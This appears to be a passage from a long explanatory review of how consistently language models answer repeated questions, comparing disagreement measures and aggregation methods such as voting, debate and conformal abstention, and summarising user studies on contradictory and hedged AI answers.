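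Bagal and colleagues ran a controlled comparison between a single model instance and several sharing the work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 1,000 customer comments, first in a single call and then split among ten parallel workers, with an eleventh call to combine their reports. Between runs, 77% of the themes changed with the single call and 84% with the team. With a third system, only 10% changed, because it looked up categories that an earlier process had already assigned to each comment instead of classifying the comments again. It would therefore repeat any mistakes the earlier process had made.

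### Turning disagreement into a score

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a model's average error rate must be at least half the rate at which pairs of its answers conflict. Answers that agree can both be wrong, so researchers need data to determine how well agreement predicts a correct answer.

Researchers measure agreement in two main ways. The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer, or sometimes the share of pairs that match. Semantic entropy starts by sorting the samples into groups that mean the same thing, usually with a second model that checks whether one answer implies another. It then measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups:

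semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of share × log₂ share)

For the person with the pain in their side, two answers of "wait" and one of "go" form groups with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. Three answers of "wait" score 0, even if each is worded differently. Without the grouping, those three would count as different answers and score 1.58 bits.

With ten samples, the measures compare like this:

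| How ten samples split | Share giving the top answer | Share of pairs that match | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.47 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 47% | 0.97 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 33% | 1.77 |

When a question has only two possible verdicts, all three measures depend only on the size of the majority, so they rank questions in the same order and results for one hold for the others. When there are more possible answers, the measures can rank questions differently. In the last two rows, for example, the most common answer has the same share, but the remaining answers are mostly one alternative in one row and spread across several in the other.

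### How well it separates right from wrong

The 719 hypotheses allow a direct check, since each has two possible verdicts and ten samples. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall. Where all ten verdicts agreed, it was right on 84% of the hypotheses. Where they split, the individual verdicts were right only about 54% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. (Both figures follow from the percentages that Cicek and colleagues published.)

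So a split is a useful warning, but unanimity raises the chance of a right answer by only four points. If a developer had the system display a caution whenever its ten answers were not unanimous, the caution would appear on 13% of the hypotheses and cover about 30% of the wrong answers. The other 70% came from the one in seven hypotheses on which the model was wrong all ten times. If the samples had been independent and 80% accurate on every hypothesis, ten wrong verdicts in a row would have happened on about one hypothesis in ten million.

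Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, found something similar on multiple-choice questions about medicine, school subjects and common sense. They drew 6 or 12 samples from each of four open models and looked only at the questions on which the samples disagreed. The most common answer to these questions was right between 45% and 53% of the time, depending on the model, which was about five percentage points better than a single sample. A user who saw only that answer would not know that it was about as likely to be wrong as right.

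It is uncertain how far this applies to a question about a pain in the side, because business hypotheses are unusual questions and a published finding can itself be mistaken. Still, both studies suggest that when a model's answers split, it tends to be close to guessing. Their results fit the theory's mixture of easy and misleading questions better than its version in which every answer is 80% reliable.

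### Mistakes that every sample repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, checking for contradictions won't reveal the error. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a model that is right 10% of the time on a question will contradict itself as often as one that is right 90% of the time. GPT-5 mini's repeated mistakes came from a strong tendency to answer "true". Its verdicts on hypotheses that the original research had failed to support were right only 16.4% of the time.

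Asking again may give the least warning of errors with the best models. In Kelly and colleagues' test of 18 models, a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the steadiest model, failed 2.2% of the time, and all four runs failed 2.1% of the time. So when one run of this model failed, the other three also failed in about 95% of cases. For the other 17 models, the figure was between 52% and 71%. Even when all four runs fail, the wrong answers can differ from one another, for example when a model miscounts objects in a picture. Other errors are likely to be identical each time, such as when a model answers the well-known version of a riddle and misses that a key condition has been changed. Missed changes to well-known questions accounted for about 8% of wrong runs across all the models.

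### Differences that are hard to count

For free-text answers, changing the rule for what counts as the same answer can more than double the measured rate of disagreement. Bagal and colleagues matched themes by the numerical similarity of the themes' names, then varied how similar the names had to be. For the same Claude Fable 5 outputs on 100 comments, the share of themes that changed between runs was 36% under the loosest rule, 55% under the main rule and 81% under the strictest. (The 55% differs from the 62% above because it comes from a fresh set of runs.) Semantic entropy has the same weakness, because a grouping rule that is too strict counts rewording as contradiction, while one that is too loose misses real contradictions.

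In the security study, two answers from Gemini 3.1 agreed on the default settings for files on a Linux computer, but only one added that private data needs stricter settings. The two answers are compatible but can lead to different outcomes, as can "wait" and "wait, but go at once if a fever starts".

Other questions have no right answer for the samples to converge on. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on moral judgements about patients, such as how responsible a person is for their own behavior, using five- or seven-point scales. Over ten runs, a typical configuration chose its most common rating between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. A low figure here may mean that the question is open, or just that the model's ratings are split between neighboring points, such as 4 and 5. It cannot mean that the model is probably wrong. A developer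 who used entropy to detect errors would therefore flag answers to the questions on which reasonable people differ.

### Errors that different models share

A person who distrusts one chatbot may try another company's, but different models contradict each other more often than a good model contradicts itself. Sasahara and colleagues quote a rate of 16 to 38% for pairs of leading models, from *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026). The rate covers models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, each answering once with the randomness turned off. On a second exam, of expert-level science questions, the range was 17 to 32%. The MMLU-Pro answers were released in 2024, so the 16 to 38% figure describes older models, and it doesn't measure how often one model reverses itself.

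Models with similar scores get some different questions wrong, which could make them useful for a second opinion, but their mistakes still overlap heavily. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while failures on the other three prompts were rare.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts that into a number of independent votes:

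effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models' opinions together carried about as much information as two independent opinions, and adding any number of similar models would not raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree.

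Disagreement among the nine models still predicted lower accuracy. When they were unanimous, they were right on 90.9% of the items, and when they were not, the majority was right on about 63%. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time.

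## Methods for resolving disagreement before answering

Suppose the chatbot generates three answers about the pain before it replies, each with a reason:

- Wait until morning, because a pulled muscle is the likeliest cause.
- Wait until morning, because most pains like this pass within a day.
- Go now, because pain that moves to the lower right can mean appendicitis.

Some methods for turning contradictory answers into one reply use only the final answers, others also consider the reasons given for them, and a few use something from outside the model.

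### Counting the votes

Self-consistency uses only the verdicts, so the chatbot counts two "waits" and one "go" and returns "wait". Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which taking 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting helps current models much less than it helped earlier ones. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol varies so little from run to run that extra runs add little.

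Long reasoning might also weaken voting directly, by making a model repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, which makes it harder for a vote to discard them. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly canceled out. Across eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on those mathematics problems whether or not the model reasoned at length. Because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with,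 voting raised their accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

Voting therefore still improves accuracy on questions that a reasoning model often gets wrong. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), taking the most common of 512 answers raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 78.9% to 92.9% on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest. But voting can require a great deal of computation. In the same paper, a smaller model needed 511 extra attempts per question, and 100 million extra tokens, to go from 68% to 82% on another contest.

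Voting, which returns the most common of several sampled answers, can raise a model's average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a right answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 answers per question from two small, older models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. On those questions the model's most common answer is usually wrong, and a vote over many samples returns it almost every time, so a user who asks again is unlikely to discover that the model's answers contradict each other.

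Ideally, a system would vote only where voting helps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that small models that did this perfectly would be more accurate than models that always vote, while using 23 to 30% of the computation. Real systems have to guess when voting will help. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agreed, and otherwise taking a vote of 64 samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, this saved more than a third of the samples but barely changed accuracy (36.8% against 36.9%).

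### Giving some votes more weight

A plain vote gives careful and muddled reasoning equal weight. Fu and colleagues score each sample by how strongly the model's probabilities favored particular tokens as it wrote. They assume that a run of near-ties between tokens indicates a weak step in the reasoning. They then add up the scores for each answer. For example, if the two "wait" samples scored 10 and 9 and the "go" sample scored 20, the chatbot would answer "go" by 20 to 19.

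When two of three answers agree, weighted voting picks the third only if its weight exceeds that of the other two combined. This takes an unusually large gap, so weighting rarely changes the result. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

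The gains that Fu and colleagues report come mostly from discarding samples. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, weighting alone raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 97.0% to 97.1%. Keeping only the 10% of samples that scored highest near the end of their reasoning raised it to 99.9%. The same filter lowered the model's score on the Harvard–MIT problems from 92.9% to 88.9%, so it can also discard good answers. The clearer benefit is reduced computation, since a system that stops weak attempts early and stops sampling once the answers agree can use up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

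Jiang and colleagues weighted answers by the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If several samples reach the same answer with similar activations, that answer scores higher:

score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × share of the votes

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A lone answer counts as perfectly similar to itself, so if the two "wait" answers have a similarity of 0.8, the chatbot answers "wait" when λ is below 0.625 and "go" when it is above. The developer has to choose λ by testing on questions with known answers, and the best value differs between models and subjects. On questions where the samples disagreed, the method added 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points to the accuracy of plain voting, depending on the model.

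Confidence helps so little partly because the model is also confident in samples that disagree with the most common answer. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option to the next best when it answered. In the dissenting samples, the median odds were at least 700 million to one. By that point the model has already written out its reasoning, and the answer follows from it.

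### Having the model read its own answers

In a further pass, the model receives the question and its earlier answers and writes a new answer. The prompt in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the earlier attempts under the question and asks the model to review them and then solve the problem. In the pain example, the new answer might be "Wait, but go now if the pain has moved to the lower right." A vote could not have returned this advice because none of the three samples gave it.

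A further pass to combine the answers also works for writing such as a letter or a report, where there are no matching answers to count. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's open-ended replies beat a reference model's 48% of the time without this pass and 56% with it. *KARL* (2026), which describes an AI agent for searching documents, reports that in 23.7% of cases on one test, the combined answer was better than all five it drew on.

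On questions with a single right answer, having the model review the answers in a further pass usually works better than voting. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using eight answers per question, with a prompt instructing the model to assess each chain of reasoning and not simply follow the majority.

| Model and test | Average single answer | Vote | Further pass |
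|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BeyondAIME | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 85.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 82.1% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

In three of the five rows, the vote did worse than a single answer. Differences were smaller in other tests. *PoTRE* (2026) reports 39.8% for its method and 38.1% for voting with Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that a related method beat voting on eight of nine tests. The exception was a set of multiple-choice medical questions, so the advantage may not extend to a plain choice between "wait" and "go".

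The benefit depends on how many of the earlier answers are right. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model sets of four of its own solutions to contest problems. As a control, the same model solved each problem again without seeing the earlier solutions.

| Right answers among the four | Vote | Further pass | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
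| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

If "go" is the right answer about the pain, the chatbot's situation resembles the middle row, where voting nearly always fails and reading the reasons often finds the right answer. With only 60 problems, the middle row's advantage over a fresh attempt could be due to chance, as could the bottom row's difference between voting and a further pass. When all four solutions were wrong, reading them lowered the model's accuracy. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 when it started afresh, and most of its wrong answers repeated one it had just read. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so part of the harm may come from having a long, distracting prompt.

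Training can make a model better at combining several solutions into one answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to do this with eight solutions, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. It scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 45.9% for voting and 44.9% for the same model without the training. The gain over voting was largest when the leading answer had few votes.

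### Debate between instances

In a debate, several instances answer separately, receive one another's answers and answer again, often for two to five rounds, and then vote. The instance that answered "go" would receive two arguments for waiting, while the others would receive its point about appendicitis. If that point changes their answers, the chatbot answers "go". If the lone instance switches instead, the result is a unanimous "wait", which looks more certain than the original split.

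*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. With five instances of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over seven tests was 72% for a single answer, 77% for a vote with no discussion and 74% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

They also proved that, in their model, discussion does not change the average belief in the right answer. Each instance keeps a tally for each verdict and adds one for every answer it reads, including its own. If every instance starts with 6 for "wait" and 4 for "go", it answers "wait" 60% of the time. Three instances will then produce an average of 1.8 "waits" and 1.2 "goes". Adding these to the tallies gives 7.8 and 5.2, so "wait" still has 60% of the total. A particular debate may move that share up or down.

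The proof treats answers as votes, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues in which debate can outperform voting under certain conditions. So far the measured advantage is small. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined four small models from different developers on seven tests. Voting scored 69.0% with 15,800 tokens per question, while two debate-style methods scored 69.5% and 70.3% with about twice as many tokens.

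Those extra tokens might help more if a single instance used them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with a chain of agents under the same limit on thinking tokens, using questions that require combining four facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 33.1% of the questions correctly and the chain answered 28.7%.

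Agreement after a debate can also be misleading. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice questions. Of the questions on which the models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's errors, and in another 17 the right answer came up but was not selected. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model corrected themselves more successfully in isolation than in an unguided debate.

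### Checking against a tool or source

Sometimes none of a model's sampled answers is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 samples per question from three open models on contest mathematics. When the majority answer was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have found it the other 57% of the time.

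Each model then wrote eight programs to calculate the answer. The majority's answer was replaced only if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and made no right ones wrong. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning almost never changed the outcome. Programs avoid arithmetic slips, though a program that runs perfectly can still solve the wrong problem. Adding a stronger model corrected up to 9 votes per 100, but the combination never clearly beat the stronger model alone.

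In the pain example, the chatbot could consult a medical guideline instead of running a program. The guideline might confirm that pain moving to the lower right is a warning sign, which would support the reasoning behind "go", but it would not show whether this person's pain has moved.

### Holding back an answer

A system can also decline to choose when the vote is close. If the chatbot advised people to wait only when that answer led by at least three votes, a two-to-one vote would not be enough, and it could refer the person to a nurse.

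Such a rule catches only the errors that come with disagreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined votes of 50 samples on GPQA Diamond. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%. Longer reasoning may not help in the same way. In both Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested, agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on than off.

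Wang, Xie and colleagues set the threshold from data, using a technique called conformal prediction. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages each option's probabilities across agents. The developer first runs the system on questions with known answers and finds a threshold that the right answer's average probability reaches at least 95% of the time. On a new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one is left, the system gives that answer. If several are left, it passes them to a person.

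Suppose the three instances put the probability that "go" is right at 20%, 30% and 90%. The averages are 47% for "go" and 53% for "wait". Both exceed a cutoff of 15%, so both options remain and the chatbot hands the question over. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, the method flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the debate had ended in agreement on a wrong answer. Simpler cutoffs, such as a minimum for the top probability, caught about as many. The conformal method's advantage is that it guarantees the remaining options include the right answer at least 95% of the time, if new questions resemble those in the calibration set.

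### Disagreement that only the user can settle

More computation can remove disagreement caused by a small sample or a reasoning error. If a model would answer "wait" 95 times in 100, a two-to-one split among three answers is due to chance, and sampling more answers will reveal the strong majority. But more samples won't remove the disagreement if the model would answer "wait" only 64 times in 100. A stronger model or a longer chain of reasoning may then resolve it, but neither can supply a fact that only the user knows.

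A developer could test whether a missing fact caused the disagreement by adding each possible version of that fact to the question. Suppose the chatbot answers "go" in 19 of 20 samples when the question includes "the pain has moved to the lower right", and "wait" in all 20 when it includes "the pain has not moved". The missing fact probably caused the original split, so the chatbot should ask about it before giving advice. If the answers still split in both versions, asking would not help. The check takes 40 more samples and works only if the model thinks of the right fact, which in this example came from the answer that lost the vote. Most of the tests described above could not measure whether a model can identify a missing fact, because their exam questions already contained the necessary facts.

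The user also has to settle disagreements about values. Two sampled answers might both give a 3% chance of appendicitis but differ on whether that justifies a trip to the hospital. A person who lives next door to one may decide to go, while someone three hours away and alone with small children may not. A majority vote replaces the user's priorities with those most common in the sampled answers.

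Debate can erase the differences in agents' priorities. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), four agents with different investment strategies first proposed holding between 10% and 50% of a portfolio in cash. After five rounds of criticizing one another's plans, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Prompting them to keep their own views made little difference. An investor who read only the final proposals would not know that the strategies had initially led to different choices.

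### What a single answer leaves out

When the chatbot replies "wait", the person learns neither that the vote was close nor why one sample disagreed. Parulekar and colleagues built a system that keeps each sample's reasoning. It breaks the reasoning into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing and counts how many samples contain each one. On one tax question, 12 samples split six to six. Both sides started from the same facts, but the wrong side relied on a miscalculation that appeared in only two samples, so the system chose the correct answer. A reader can find the mistake because the system kept both lines of reasoning. Its accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as voting, but it used four times as many tokens.

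Reporting the vote share as a confidence level would mislead people. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's leading answer on GPQA Diamond had the support of 89% of samples on average but was right only 48% of the time. A developer can fit a correction using questions with known answers, but it may not work for another model. When Althoubi fitted a confidence formula on Google's Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, from another developer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a formula fitted on Olmo 3 itself.

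Of these methods, conformal prediction comes closest to giving the user a calibrated statement, but its 95% coverage is an average across questions, not a probability for the one the person asked. It is also least informative when there are only two verdicts. If both "wait" and "go" remain, the person learns that the system could not rule out either, but not whether the chance of an emergency is nearer 20% or 60%.

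## Experiments in which one AI system gives several answers

Resolving a disagreement spares people the work of weighing contradictory answers, but it hides a warning that the system may be wrong. Several experiments have tested how people respond when they see this warning. Some show separate answers that contradict each other, others put the contradiction inside a single answer, and one uses a statement of uncertainty instead.

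### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person gave an answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called "Infomigo". They then answered three questions about the passages and rated the assistant's capacity. They could not look anything up.

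The passages came from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, which sometimes gave the right answer (the United Kingdom) and sometimes a wrong one (Germany). The researchers edited the supporting details to fit each country and paraphrased the passages to make extra versions. They tested every ordered combination of right and wrong passages in sets of one, two and three. This gave 14 arrangements (two, four and eight, respectively), with 18 people in each.

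People who read contradictory passages rated the assistant as less capable. In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, contradiction lowered the rating by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23) and raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20). Both effects are small. Before the adjustment for other factors, people who read contradictory passages and people who read consistent ones had similar comprehension scores.

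"Comprehension" here means the share of the three questions that a person answered correctly. One question asked for the main answer, and people who had read only correct passages did far better on it, so the score partly reflects whether people ended up with the truth, as well as how well they read. Contradiction helped most on that question (0.24) and less on a detail that the passages worded differently (0.15). It had no significant effect on a detail that they all shared. One participant wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". People did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first.

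The gain in comprehension was significant for people who read two passages (0.11) but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were tiring to compare, so readers counted answers instead. One reader was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Counting this way is a manual version of self-consistency and has the same weakness when the majority is wrong. However, the difference in significance does not establish that the two groups differed.

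The researchers also resampled their data to imitate assistants that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages beat one at every level, and the advantage grew with accuracy. This counts against the idea that contradictions produce the benefit, because a very accurate assistant seldom contradicts itself. At 98% accuracy, about 96% of the simulated pairs consist of two right passages, so the advantage must come mainly from reading the right answer twice, or from chance among the 18 people who did so. Lee and colleagues advise developers to show one answer when accuracy is above 90% and two when it is lower. Their simulation favored two passages above 90% as well, so the first half of that advice rests on a judgement about the risk of exposing people to needless errors.

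### Less obedient, but no more discerning

Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 (95%) switched to the AI's answer when nothing they read conflicted. Fifteen of the 57 had read only one passage. When two passages contradicted a third, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority's answer. Lee and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that contradictions encourage critical reading.

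Their figures also allow a harder test, because they separate people who should have switched from people who should not.

| What people read | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Switched when the AI was wrong and they were right |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

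The share of people following good advice fell by 24 percentage points (from 95% to 71%), and the share following bad advice fell by 26 (from 95% to 69%). If contradictions had made people more discerning, the drop would have been mostly in bad advice. The counts are too small to rule out a modest difference, but people seem to have become less willing to follow the AI's recommendations in general.

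It was reasonable for these readers to discount the answers somewhat, since a two-to-one split is no better evidence than a single answer, and they could not know how accurate Infomigo was.

The table has no row for two passages that contradict each other, a case with no majority to follow. The experiment therefore has no reliance figure for the display that Lee and colleagues recommend for less accurate systems. The study also used only one trivia question, one wrong answer and text from a model that is now several generations old. Nothing depended on the answer, and a person deciding whether to go to hospital might read three replies more carefully or with more panic.

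### Ten answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues showed people ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question under three conditions: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colors. Questionnaire responses about effort, trust and how human the system seemed did not differ significantly between the conditions.

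That result is weak evidence either way. An experiment with 19 people would probably detect only a large effect. Half of the participants also saw both sets of ten before the single answer, and almost certainly remembered them when they rated it.

The interviews are more useful because they suggest that people interpret disagreement differently depending on the question. One participant with a logic riddle was inclined to trust a single answer "because I don't know any better", but took several different answers to mean that the system had no idea. People who had asked for advice on work-life balance were more open to different answers. One said that with several replies "I can always find some information that I really approve of". That is pleasant when choosing a hobby, but it is dangerous when deciding whether to see a doctor, because someone who wants to stay at home can pick the answer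 that advises waiting.

Consistent answers also persuaded people. One participant who kept getting the same main answer to a question about Jupiter's density "wouldn't even check Google". Another thought that ten matching replies came from a reliable database. Both treated repetition as confirmation, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The riddle shows how counting answers can fail. It describes three people from different families and asks which of them has an elder brother. Keira has a brother but is the eldest child in her family. Olive is the youngest in hers but has a sister. Clarissa is also the youngest in her family and has a brother, so she is the answer. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print as an example, eight begin by naming Keira. Two of those eight then reason their way to Clarissa without correcting the opening line. A reader who counted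 the opening lines would get the riddle wrong, but could get it right by following the reasoning.

### Contradictions inside one answer

A contradiction within one reply is easier to show than ten replies, and it can happen unplanned. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from a fictional AI called "Theta" that was wrong half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for Theta's answers, and three of the 12 that defended a wrong answer contradicted it. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent.

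People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was coherent and 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself. Their accuracy therefore rose from 16.7% to 30.3%, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. More importantly, the contradictory explanations contained the facts needed to correct them, so people may have worked out the right answer from the population figures rather than just becoming suspicious. Two bare replies of "wait" and "go" contain no such facts. The study also has no data on how a contradiction affects people's use of good advice, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one.

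Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, filled that gap by putting contradictions into both right and wrong answers. Across 604 people, agreement fell from 85% for consistent replies to 62% for contradictory ones. Contradictions also affected people's confidence and accuracy. But the main statistical model assumed that contradictions affect agreement equally for right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People had little knowledge to help them do so, because the researchers had chosen questions outside common knowledge. Overall, people agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

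People's beliefs about the system changed how much a contradiction affected their judgment. Before answering questions, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. These participants agreed with only 57% of the contradictory replies, although they accepted consistent ones as readily as other participants did. By contrast, several people in the Nobel experiment thought the AI had become confused by conflicting information. A system that shows contradictory answers may therefore need to explain where they come from.

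In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding source links to answers without explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The evidence on contradictions cannot show that they improve reliance in both of these ways. However, the links were real and mostly accurate, and people clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases.

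### What happens when people ask again

Before that experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the person ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants then worked through the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong.

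Asking again raised people's confidence more often than it improved their accuracy. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they changed from a wrong answer to a right one, as ChatGPT had in two of those cases. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. People's reasons for feeling surer included that ChatGPT had repeated itself, and their reasons for feeling less sure included that it had changed its answer.

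Participants who noticed a reversal often continued the conversation. One saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, spent three more rounds checking the individual facts, and reached the right answer. The study had too few participants to measure this effect, but the example suggests that, at best, a contradiction can lead someone to check the facts behind an answer instead of just asking for a verdict.

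### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could express uncertainty in a single reply instead of giving contradictory ones, for example, "I'm not sure, but you can probably wait until morning." Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such wording on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. The AI never hedged for one group. It hedged on half of its answers for the other two, in the first person for one and impersonally for the other. A fourth group had no AI. People in all four groups could search the internet.

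| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |

Compared with no hedging, only the first-person hedge made a significant difference, and it did so on all four measures. This does not prove that "I" is the better word, because when the researchers compared the two wordings directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with the first-person hedge.

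The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so "I'm not sure" was as likely to precede a right answer as a wrong one. After further analysis, the researchers attributed the gain to people relying less on the AI's wrong answers. The most likely reason is that people checked the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also about as accurate when the AI had not hedged (73.6%) as when it had (75.7%), which suggests that occasional hedging made them more careful throughout.

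Random hedging would be a poor policy for a more reliable system. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, nearly every random hedge leads someone to check a correct answer. In this experiment, people without the AI were at least as accurate as any group that had it, and they took about a minute and a half per question, compared with about two minutes for the others. Almost anything that made people rely less on such an assistant was likely to help when they also had a working search engine. The same caution applies to the experiments with Theta, which was also wrong half the time.

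### When lower trust is a correction

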